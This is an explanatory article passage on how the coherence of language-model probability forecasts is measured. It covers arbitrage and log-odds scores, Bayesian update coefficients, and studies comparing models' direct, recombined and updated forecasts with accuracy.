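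The theorem shows whether beliefs are coherent, but it doesn't measure how incoherent they are. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that a bettor who is certain to win $1 can multiply every stake by a million and so win $1 million. A useful score therefore has to limit the bets. Paleka and colleagues do this by letting the prices move, and Andrews and Sarkar by capping the stakes.

### Betting against prices that move

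Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that adjusts its prices as people bet. Someone who moves the price of a question from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss. Buying pushes the price up, which limits even a guaranteed profit. A bet on a conditional question pays nothing if the condition never comes true.

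The arbitrage score is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee whatever happens. For the product rule, Paleka and colleagues derive the best trades exactly. If the model gives a cut 0.40, a recession supposing a cut 0.50 and the two together 0.30, the arbitrageur moves these prices to about 0.435, 0.567 and 0.247. The new prices satisfy the product rule, and the payoffs in dollars are:

| Outcome | Cut | Recession supposing a cut | Both | Total |
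|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, recession | +0.0838 | +0.1257 | −0.1960 | +0.0135 |
| Cut, no recession | +0.0838 | −0.1438 | +0.0735 | +0.0135 |
| No cut | −0.0600 | 0 | +0.0735 | +0.0135 |

All three outcomes pay the same. If one paid less than the others, the arbitrageur could adjust the prices to raise it at their expense, and the guaranteed profit would go up. The profit is

−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

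where a is the stated joint probability, 0.30, and b is the product of the other two answers, 0.20. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01. This is roughly what an arbitrageur could earn from a forecaster who gives 0.50 to an event and 0.60 to its opposite. The model therefore fails. The same method applied to the law of total probability, with 0.45 against 0.32, gives a profit of about 0.018, another failure.

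A theorem about scoring forecasts explains why such a profit always exists. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that, under any continuous proper rule, for each incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible outcome. No forecast scores better than a coherent one in every outcome. In the paper's example, one forecaster gives 0.95 to an event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it, while another gives them 0.60 and 0.90. Under squared error, the second forecaster gets a smaller penalty in all three possible outcomes. The market maker pays the difference between two logarithmic scores, so the $0.0135 is the amount by which the arbitrageur's prices outscore the model's, though the arbitrageur's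 prices could still be far from the truth.

The profit grows roughly with the square of the gap. If a model answers 0.50 for an event and 0.51 for its opposite, the profit is about 0.0001. If it answers 0.50 and 0.60, the gap is ten times as large and the profit is about 0.01, a hundred times as much. A few bad failures can therefore dominate an average over many checks. Paleka and colleagues also add up profits across questions, so the total grows with the number of checks.

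Their alternative, the frequentist score, divides the gap by a measure of random error. This is the error a forecaster would make if they estimated each probability by repeatedly simulating the world and counting how often the event occurs. The threshold is 0.14, which again corresponds to answers of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its opposite. The answers 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30 give a score of 0.18, so the model fails this test as well.

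Both scores evaluate each small group of questions separately, so they can miss a conflict between groups. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 0.40 chance of winning the same election. Any two of these answers are coherent together, but all three add up to 1.20, so only a check that includes all three will find the conflict.

### Betting with a limited stake

Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by scoring the whole list of answers at once. They keep the prices fixed and let the arbitrageur stake at most $1 in total, counting bets for and against. The score is the largest profit that the arbitrageur can guarantee:

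maximum over stakes b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of (minimum over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem for which fast methods exist.

Andrews and Sarkar ask only for unconditional probabilities, so the interest-rate case needs different questions. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.20 to a cut followed by a recession, 0.12 to a recession without a cut, and 0.45 to a recession. The arbitrageur buys a third of a $1 bet on each of the two combinations and sells a third of a $1 bet on a recession. The purchases cost $0.107 and the sale brings in $0.15. The payouts cancel whatever happens, leaving a profit of (0.45 − 0.32)/3 = $0.043.

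Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to find the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. That forecast is 0.243, 0.163 and 0.407, which changes each answer by 0.043. The arbitrageur's guaranteed profit can't exceed this distance. If the arbitrageur placed the same bets at the coherent prices, their average profit would be zero under the distribution that agrees with those prices. The model's prices differ from the coherent ones by at most 0.043 for each dollar staked, and the arbitrageur stakes only one dollar, so the average profit at the model's prices is at most 0.043. A guaranteed profit can't be higher than the average. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to show that the arbitrageur can always reach this limit.

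Adding events to the list can't lower the score, because the arbitrageur can choose not to bet on them. It can raise the score by making new bets possible. With only two of the three election candidates on the list, the score is zero. Once the examiner adds the third, the arbitrageur can sell a third of a $1 bet on each, collect $0.40 and pay out at most $0.33. The score rises to 0.067, even though the model's first two answers haven't changed. Comparing two models' scores is therefore fair only if both answered the same list of questions.

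The type of cap also affects the result. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, caps each stake separately, which turns the distance into a weighted average of the changes to all the answers. Suppose a model's answers about rain and no rain sum to 1.10, which gives a score of 0.05 under Andrews and Sarkar's method. If the examiner adds a pair of answers about an unrelated event, that score stays at 0.05 whether the new pair is coherent or also sums to 1.10, because it measures the size of the worst conflict and not the number of conflicts. With equal weights, Kato's distance would be 0.025 if the new pair were coherent and 0.05 if it also summed to 1.10.

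Neither distance measures how poorly calibrated the separate answers are. Kato describes an event that happens in half of all cases. A model gives the event a probability of 1 when it will happen and 0 when it won't, but always gives its opposite a probability of 0.50. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet each pair sums to either 0.50 or 1.50, so an arbitrageur with $1 to stake can make a certain profit of $0.25 on each pair.

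### The log-odds residual and extreme probabilities

The log-odds residual, which is 0.55 in the interest-rate case, is simpler because it involves no bets. Unlike the arbitrage profits, it also has a sign, which is positive here because the direct answer is higher than the implied value.

A large residual means there is a large error in the direct answer or the implied value. Whatever the correct probability is, the two errors must add up to at least 0.55, so one of them must be at least 0.275. A residual of zero doesn't show that the model's answers are correct, because errors can cancel. If the model had put the probability of a recession at 0.65 supposing a cut and 0.10 supposing no cut, the implied value would still have been 0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.32.

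The scale stretches without limit as probabilities approach 0 or 1. A residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, but only about a tenth of a point near 1%. An answer of exactly 0 or 1 would make the residual infinite, so Potash replaces anything below 0.01 with 0.01 and anything above 0.99 with 0.99. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 9.6% of the answers in his test were at or beyond these limits.

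The next table compares the scores for a model that gives different answers to two wordings of the same question. The residuals are calculated without Potash's limits.

| The two answers | Gap in percentage points | Log-odds residual | Arbitrage score | Profit on a $1 stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.32 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.018 | 0.065 |
| 0.14 and 0.01 | 13 | 2.78 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.9 | 2.31 | 0.005 | 0.0045 |

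By log-odds, the disagreement between 0.01 and 0.001 is four times as large as the one between 0.45 and 0.32. By the arbitrage score, it is less than a third as large and doesn't count as a failure. With Potash's limits, the residual for this pair would be zero. The best treatment depends on what the answers are for. Someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster needs to know if the risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. For a question about an election, a difference that small hardly matters, and a few such answers could dominate an average of log-odds residuals.

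### The correlation between expected and observed updates

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient applies Bayes' theorem to a model's updates. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the next words in a text, rather than by asking the model to state probabilities. In one example, a speaker names a favourite author. They compare the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" before and after the speaker mentions a preference for reading "social observers". They also measure the probability of this remark when the speaker has already named one author or the other. They compare two authors at a time because nobody could list every author the speaker might name.

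By Bayes' theorem, the remark should change the log-odds between the two authors by the logarithm of the ratio of the remark's probabilities given each author. This is the expected update, and the observed update is the actual change in the log-odds. The coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates across all the examples.

A correlation measures how closely the points follow an upward-sloping straight line, however steep the line is. Suppose a model always moves half as far as it should on the log-odds scale. In the interest-rate case, it would go from 0.32 to 0.41 instead of 0.50 on news of a cut, and to 0.26 instead of 0.20 on news of no cut. Every update would be too small, but the points would lie exactly on a line, so the correlation would be 1. Adding the same amount to every observed update wouldn't change the correlation either. For a Llama model with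 8 billion parameters, Imran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 but a slope of only 0.46, where correct updating would give a slope of 1.

They also considered the average squared difference between the expected and observed updates, which does penalize updates that are too small. But a model that assigned every possible word the same probability would get a perfect score, because its expected and observed updates would always be zero. Any model can improve its score by making its probabilities more equal. The correlation is less vulnerable to this problem, and reporting the slope with it restores some of the information about the size of the updates. However, a slope below 1 doesn't prove that a model updates too little, because random errors in the expected updates also lower the slope.

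## Whether conditional forecasts fit a model's other forecasts

Researchers began testing language models' forecasts against equations like these in 2023 and have found conflicts ever since. Models whose conditional forecasts fit their other forecasts better have tended to be more accurate. But when a model's direct answer disagrees with the recombined answer (the value calculated from its other answers), neither is reliably the wrong one.

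### The first tests

Fluri and colleagues started with chess, which programs already played far better than people. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Swapping the two sides' pieces shouldn't change the score, and it changed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or reflecting boards without pawns shouldn't change it either, but it changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions. The researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant suspects bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

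Their forecasting test compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4, on 51 pairs of possible events between 2024 and 2050. For each pair, the models gave the probability of each event alone and of each event supposing the other. With these four answers, the product rule gives two ways to calculate the probability that both events happen. In the interest-rate case, the first gives 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. If the model also gives 0.45 to a recession and 0.625 to a cut supposing a recession, the second gives 0.45 × 0.625 = 0.281. Fluri and colleagues used the square root of the difference between the two results as their score, which here is √0.081 = 0.285, and called any score above 0.2 a strong violation.

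| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Both routes to a joint probability agree | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the first three checks. On the conditional check, strong violations fell only from 35 to 30 of the 51 pairs, which could easily be due to chance. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complex checks might keep exposing errors even in far better models.

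However, the square root makes the test for conditional questions much stricter than the others, so the table doesn't show that these questions are harder. Two routes count as a strong violation if they differ by just over 0.04, while the probabilities of an event and its negation have to add up to less than 0.80 or more than 1.20.

When Fluri and colleagues asked the models exactly the same question four times, random variation in the answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on the conditional check rose from 30 back to 35 of the 51 pairs.

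Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in such errors. They asked four models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, for example whether a randomly chosen day in England would be rainy or cold. They asked no conditional questions, but they did ask about combinations, which gave them sums that should equal zero, such as

P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold)

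The models' sums tended to differ from zero in the same way as people's. They were too high when more probabilities were added than subtracted, and the size of the error depended on the number of extra terms. A pull towards 0.50 in every answer would produce this pattern. If each answer moves a fifth of the way to 0.50, it equals 80% of the underlying probability plus 0.10, so the extra term in the sum above makes the total 0.10 too high.

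Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a model behaves as if it combined a few imagined samples of the event with a prior expectation that probabilities are moderate. An explanation based on random noise fits their results about as well. Larger models' estimates were pulled less toward the middle and had smaller errors, but no model was fully coherent.

### Ten checks on eight models

Paleka and colleagues wanted to know whether coherence predicts accuracy, so they needed questions whose outcomes they could look up but the models couldn't have read about. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold, resolved between May and mid-August 2024. They also used 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles, resolved in July and August 2024. They found the outcomes of the news questions with a search tool, which had an error rate below 5%.

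GPT-4o then combined the questions into logically related sets. Random selection would have paired unrelated questions, as in the researchers' example of SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. A model therefore rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the highest-rated ones. In a further check, a model rejected sets with faulty logic, such as those where the "negation" wasn't the exact opposite of the original question.

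Some of the paired events had little to do with each other. In one example, the forecaster estimates the probability that the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, first supposing that the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026 and then supposing that they don't. A forecaster who thinks the election is irrelevant can pass by giving the same probability in both cases and when nothing is supposed about the election. Checking these forecasts against the law of total probability then shows little more than whether rewording the question changes the answer.

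The forecasters were eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some were prompted both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model answered every question in a separate query. Most answered 500 sets of questions for each of the ten checks, but o1-preview answered only 50 because it was expensive to run.

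Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The next table shows the correlation across forecasters between the Brier score and the average arbitrage profit. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last two columns give the share of sets on which o1-mini failed.

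| Check | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, site questions | o1-mini failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Three-event chain | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
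| Event no likelier than its consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| "X and Y" within the limits set by X and Y | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| "X or Y" within the limits set by X and Y | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| X plus Y equals "X or Y" plus "X and Y" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| "X or Y" equals X plus "Y but not X" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |

All ten checks use the same unit of profit, so their failure rates are easier to compare than the 2023 rates. Conditional questions don't stand out as especially hard. On the site questions, o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, broke the simple rule about an event and its negation more often than the product rule, which involves a conditional forecast. On the news questions, it broke the product rule more often.

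Scores on the product rule and the three-event chain correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions, but scores on the law of total probability, the rule that the model in the interest-rate case broke, did not. Part of the difference comes from the choice of score. Replacing the arbitrage profit with the frequentist score raises the correlation for the law of total probability from 0.20 to 0.77 on the site questions, although it is still only 0.06 on the news questions. A few very large profits may have distorted the averages.

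The pull towards 0.50 that Zhu and Griffiths described may also play a part. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are those in the first section's table, but it moves every answer a fifth of the way to 0.50. It then gives 0.42 to a cut, 0.50 to a recession supposing a cut, 0.26 to a recession supposing no cut, 0.356 to a recession and 0.26 to both together. The law of total probability implies

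0.42 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.26 = 0.361

which almost equals the direct answer of 0.356. But the product rule implies 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.21 for both together, five points below the stated 0.26. If weaker models hedge more, as Zhu and Griffiths' results suggest, the product rule will expose them and the law of total probability will miss them. This can't be the whole story, because hedged answers also pass the negation check, which had a correlation of 0.60 on the site questions.

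### Coherence, accuracy and general ability

Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested too few forecasters to be sure the pattern will hold for later ones. With twelve forecasters, for example, a correlation of 0.71 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9, and a correlation of −0.11 with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.5. The real uncertainty is greater, since several forecasters used the same model with different prompts. The product rule may also stand out partly by chance, since it was the best of ten checks on the site questions. Its high correlation on the news questions is some reassurance, but both sets of questions tested the same forecasters. The researchers left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because a few very poor ones would have made the correlation look stronger.

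General ability could explain the correlation without any direct link between coherence and accuracy, because a better model tends to do better at everything. Paleka and colleagues compared their results with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. These error rates correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The average arbitrage profit over all ten checks correlated with the Brier score only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49.

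The product rule's figures of 0.92 and 0.71 are harder to explain this way. If general ability were the only link, and MMLU measured it perfectly, coherence could not track accuracy more closely than MMLU scores do. Either MMLU is a poor measure of the relevant ability, which is quite possible because it tests known facts, or the product rule measures something more specific to forecasting. There are too few forecasters to tell which.

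Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in a larger group of 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. However, they asked no conditional questions, and the training data for some of the models may have included the outcomes.

Comparing a model with a later version of itself removes many of the differences between companies and model sizes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies Paleka and colleagues' checks to a small open model, Qwen3-8B, before and after it was trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. The training reduced arbitrage profits by 15% overall. The average violation of the limits on "X and Y" fell from 0.016 to 0.004, but the model got worse at giving an event and its negation probabilities that sum to 1. Learning to forecast seems to make a model more coherent in some ways but not in others.

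A correlation between coherence and accuracy across models can help someone choose between two forecasters. It doesn't show that a particular forecast is wrong or guarantee that making a forecaster more coherent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried to make a forecaster more coherent, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy.

### A forecaster from 2026

The models in that study date from 2024. Forecasting systems have since become much more accurate, but their forecasts still contradict each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with news search on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. For each question, another model wrote its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next.

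The mean squared error for an event and its negation was 0.047, the same as if the two probabilities in every pair added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. For the sets of alternatives it was 0.224, equivalent to a constant miss of about 47 points. A forecaster with that error might give three candidates in an election probabilities that add up to 147%.

Potash asked conditional questions, which Yuan and colleagues did not. The best of the 2026 models he tested came close to satisfying the law of total probability, but his questions were about records supplied in the prompt. A model that reasons well from supplied records may still be incoherent about a recession or an election, where it has to judge for itself what is relevant.

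### Whether the direct or the recombined answer is wrong

The strongest evidence against direct answers comes from questions about groups of people. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' estimates obey the law of total probability by dividing populations into smaller and smaller groups. For example, an examiner could ask a model what share of adults support a policy, then ask separately about adults under 50 and adults 50 or older, and average those two answers, weighted by group size. Dividing each group again, say by education, gives four groups, and two more rounds give sixteen. A coherent model would produce the same overall figure at every stage.

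Wolf and colleagues found that leading models often violated this rule across several kinds of problem. When the prompt described groups of people, estimates combined from smaller groups were often closer to human data than direct estimates for the whole population. The researchers call this pattern the macro fallacy, and it persisted when they divided the population differently or changed what the model had to estimate. They conclude that the models have information about the smaller groups that they don't reliably use when asked about the whole population. A prompt change they call implicit prompting recovered part of the benefit.

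Averaging could also produce some of this improvement. Suppose each of a model's answers is off by about 0.10 at random. In the interest-rate case, the recombined probability of a recession would be off by only about 0.08, because errors in the two branches partly cancel. With sixteen groups of equal size, the random error would fall to a quarter of its original size, even if the model knew no more about the groups than about the whole. An examiner can check for this by asking the direct question sixteen times and averaging the replies. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the answers share, so if the recombined forecast is still more accurate than this average, that would be better evidence of unused knowledge.

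Yuan and colleagues improved their forecaster's Brier score by 6.6% when they averaged ten runs of the same question, but by only 2.8% when they moved the answers to the nearest coherent set.

Recombining can also magnify errors, depending on the equation. To calculate the probability of a recession given a cut, an examiner divides the joint probability by the probability of a cut. If the probability of a cut is 0.40, an error of 0.05 in the joint probability becomes an error of 0.125 in the result. The ratios calculated from the students' answers about coloured shapes were inaccurate for a similar reason.

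Survey predictions also provide evidence against recombining. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares two ways of predicting the results of 100 survey questions from Pew, a polling organisation. In one, the model described how the population would answer. In the other, it answered as one imagined person at a time, and the researchers tallied the replies. The direct descriptions were closer to Pew's results than the tallies were, even on the 25 questions that the model described worst. Choosing imagined people who better matched the population did not help.

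The reason seems to be that a model playing a given role usually repeats the same answer. If 60% of every group would say yes, and the model always gives each group's most likely answer, the tally will be 100% yes. Recombining makes more sense when the model estimates the spread of opinion within each group, as in Wolf and colleagues' design.

Wolf and colleagues' result may not carry over to counterfactual-update questions. A question about adults under 50 is conditional in the mathematical sense, but the model doesn't have to suppose anything, because these people exist and surveys have published their opinions. To answer a question about a recession after a rate cut, the model has to work out the consequences of something that hasn't happened. The students who were asked to suppose an election result were poor at this, and if a model has the same difficulty, the recombined figure would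 be calculated from bad conditional answers.

Potash's questions had exact solutions, so he could tell which answer was wrong. The recombined answer was closer to the truth in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so the direct answer had a slight advantage overall. Where the two differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, the recombined answer was closer 64% of the time for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (25 cases) but only 28% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (32 cases). These samples are small, but they suggest that a rule for choosing between the two answers could make one model more accurate and another less accurate.

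An examiner can therefore try both methods on questions with known answers to decide which to trust for a particular model and type of question. Without such a trial, even a compromise between the two answers can make the forecast that matters worse. Predd and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some coherent set of answers has a better total score, but not that each answer improves. If the model's 0.45 for a recession was right and its conditional answers were wrong, moving the 0.45 towards 0.32 makes that forecast worse. Yuan and colleagues also asked a language model with no special training to reconcile conflicting forecasts. The reconciled forecasts were perfectly coherent on their checks, but the Brier score was 4% worse than before.

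They had more success with a second model that they trained to read the forecaster's reasoning as well as its probabilities. It improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% when they removed the reasoning. The reasoning can show, for instance, that the forecaster used a recent news report in one forecast but missed it in another. In the interest-rate case, an examiner could look for a similar difference between the model's reasons for 0.45 and its reasons for the three answers that imply 0.32.

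## Whether models update as far as their own answers imply

When an examiner tells a model that the central bank has cut rates, the model's earlier answers imply that its probability of a recession should rise from 0.32 to 0.50, as long as it believes the news. In most experiments on updating, models tended to update in the right direction, but by too little in some settings and too much in others. Few of these experiments used the model's own answers as the standard.

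### Updates in base models

Imran and colleagues did use the model's own probabilities. They had GPT-4o write material for ten categories, such as novelists and schools of philosophy, with at least five options, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation openings in each. They then measured the probability the model under test gave each option before the evidence, the probability it gave the option afterwards, and the probability it gave the evidence if that option were true (the likelihood). Each came from a separate run, so the model couldn't adjust one figure to fit another. Comparing the options two at a time gave 6,460 expected and observed updates for each model.

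The models were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The table compares a small and a large model from each family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation of expected and observed updates | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
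| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |
| GPT-2 | 0.1 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.2 and 12.0 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |

Larger models were more coherent by this measure. Across all the models tested, the coefficient in the third column correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. It was also higher in models that did better on four of six standard benchmarks. Fluri and colleagues had seen almost no improvement on their conditional check between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest that a score based on error size, like the one Fluri and colleagues used, can penalize a model for more confident predictions.

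Yet every model updated too little. Correct updating would give a slope of 1, but the slopes in the table range from 0.295 to 0.482. When told of a rate cut, a model with a slope in that range would raise its probability of a recession from 0.32 to between 0.37 and 0.40, instead of to 0.50.

Random error in the expected updates also flattens the slope, but it probably can't explain the whole shortfall. Such error lowers the correlation too, so the correlation limits how much flattening it can have caused. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true updates, the true slope is at most the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation. For the larger Llama model this limit is

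0.457 / 0.739² = 0.84

The same calculation gives limits between 0.74 and 0.93 for seven of the other nine models. For the two smallest models, the limit is above 1, so random error alone could explain their low slopes. The larger models seem to update too little, but the shortfall may be much smaller than their measured slopes suggest.

The slope was lowest for the evidence to which a model assigned the least probability. The evidence ranges in length from phrases such as "subtle irony" to passages of several lines. Each extra word makes a text less probable and adds another chance of error to the likelihood, so measurement error would produce this pattern. It would also appear if models gave too little weight to long or unusual remarks.

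None of the models had more than about 15 billion parameters, and Imran and colleagues warn against extending the results to larger models or to those with further training. It's also unclear whether the probabilities a model assigns to words match the probabilities a chatbot would state.

### Updates on real news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, asked models for their confidence directly. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and used forecasters' comments as a sign that something had happened. For each comment, they searched the preceding week's news and kept the best match, which produced 1,613 pairs of questions and articles. Each model answered once with the question alone and once with a snippet of the article added. They compared the change in its confidence with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast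 between the two corresponding dates.

The models updated much less than the human forecasters did. It is less clear whether they updated in the right direction. The paper's summary describes them as often doing so, but its results section reports low agreement with people. Both could be true, because the measure classifies each response only as up, down or no change. A model that doesn't update when people do therefore counts as disagreeing with them, even if it never updates in the wrong direction.

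Two features of the design may make the models look less responsive than they are. The human forecasters could have read dozens of reports between the two dates, while the model received one snippet. The model also gave its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which cannot show a rise from 60% to 65%, the researchers' own example of a sensible update. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to leading systems, though models with extra training in reasoning did better than counterparts without it.

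### Facts revealed in a simulated world

In a simulation, researchers can measure how far a forecast should move on a piece of news, which nobody knows in the real world. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations found cities, trade and fight. They paused eight games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times with different random numbers. If one civilization ends up ahead of another in 300 of a game's 1,000 continuations, the correct probability of that outcome is 0.30. If a certain war breaks out in 200 of those continuations, and the civilization ends up ahead in 100 of the 200, the correct probability given the war is 0.50.

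Each of 24 models read a report on a game at turn 60 and answered a question about turn 120 or later. In the same conversation, the researchers then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, for example that a civilization had gained at least four cities, and asked the question again. They used 400 pairs of question and fact. The gain is how much the squared error fell from the first answer to the second, with both answers measured against the correct probability given the fact.

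In the 185 pairs where the fact changed the correct probability by more than 0.05, 86% to 94% of the updates went the right way. But the average gain over all 400 pairs was −0.002, and only 7 of the 24 models gained on average. When the researchers resampled the eight games to estimate uncertainty, the average gain ranged from −0.016 to 0.009, so the updates may have helped or hurt slightly.

These models updated too much on average. Their answers changed by 0.18, while the correct probabilities changed by only 0.07. When Lee and colleagues plotted the models' average move for each pair against the correct move, the slope was 1.03, almost ideal, so the models were not overshooting by a constant factor. But the correlation was only 0.59. The moves were scattered widely around the right size, and many were large even though the fact hardly mattered.

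The prompt may have encouraged this. It presented a fact as having been "revealed to you" and asked the model to reason about what, if anything, that fact changed. A reader would naturally assume that the examiner had picked an important fact. By contrast, the base models that updated too little received their evidence as an ordinary remark in a conversation.

The results also differed by the kind of fact:

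| Revealed fact | Pairs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| About a civilization that the question doesn't mention | 36 | +0.008 |
| Related to the question, but only weakly | 36 | +0.003 |
| A change in the quantity the question asks about, such as lost cities when the question is about the number of cities | 56 | −0.053 |
| The same kind of change when the question is about something else, such as territory | 172 | +0.005 |
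| Relevant only through further inference, such as a new war when the question is about a later alliance | 100 | +0.010 |

Updating reduced accuracy most where the connection was most obvious. In that group, 23 of the 24 models became less accurate, all except OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Errors in the models' first answers may partly explain this. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.30 when the correct figure is 0.50, and news of lost cities then lowers the correct figure to 0.45. If the model drops to 0.20, it has moved in the right direction, but its squared error rises from 0.0225 to 0.0625. Moving in the wrong direction, to 0.35, would have reduced its error. On the main set of yes-or-no questions about the same games, all 24 models' forecasts were too low on average, so cases like this could be common.

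The facts about uninvolved civilizations should have changed the answers very little, yet the average gain was about as large as for the facts that called for inference. Something other than the content of the facts must have improved those second answers, perhaps the chance to think again. The same thing could explain the small gains in the other groups.

Errors in the first answers were also much larger than the effect of the facts. After the facts were revealed, the models' average squared error was 0.119. A forecaster who knew the correct probability at turn 60 and ignored the new fact would have had an error of 0.015. Part of the models' error was unavoidable because the report left out much of the game's state, but using the average result for similar questions in the other games would have given an error of 0.064.

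The gain therefore measures accuracy, not coherence. The model whose probability fell from 0.30 to 0.20 might have given 0.20 beforehand if asked to suppose that the cities had been lost. Its update would then exactly match what its own answers implied, but its gain would still be negative.

### Changes that someone imposes

The same researchers tested interventions, or do(X), with a simulated epidemic in a region of 5,000 people. They gave the models a description of the first 20 days and asked them to predict how many people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. In some prompts, they added that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would get a vaccine on day 21, and that the vaccine cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. They used a separate conversation for each version.

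Here, 22 of the 23 models with complete results used the added sentence to do better than they would have by repeating their own forecasts for an epidemic without a vaccine. The vaccination campaign is imposed, so a model only has to work out its effects. In the strategy game, a model also has to consider that losing three cities may be a sign of a weak army or a strong neighbour.

That difference might make interventions easier, but the two experiments can't show whether it does. The vaccine had a far greater effect than most of the revealed facts. In the region where the disease spread most slowly, the median number of new infections between days 20 and 40 was 1,669 without a vaccine, 863 with a quarter of the population vaccinated and 55 with 90% vaccinated. Any forecast that moved substantially downwards would have improved. The prompt also described exactly how the vaccine worked, while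 in the strategy game the models had to judge what a lost city or a new war would lead to.

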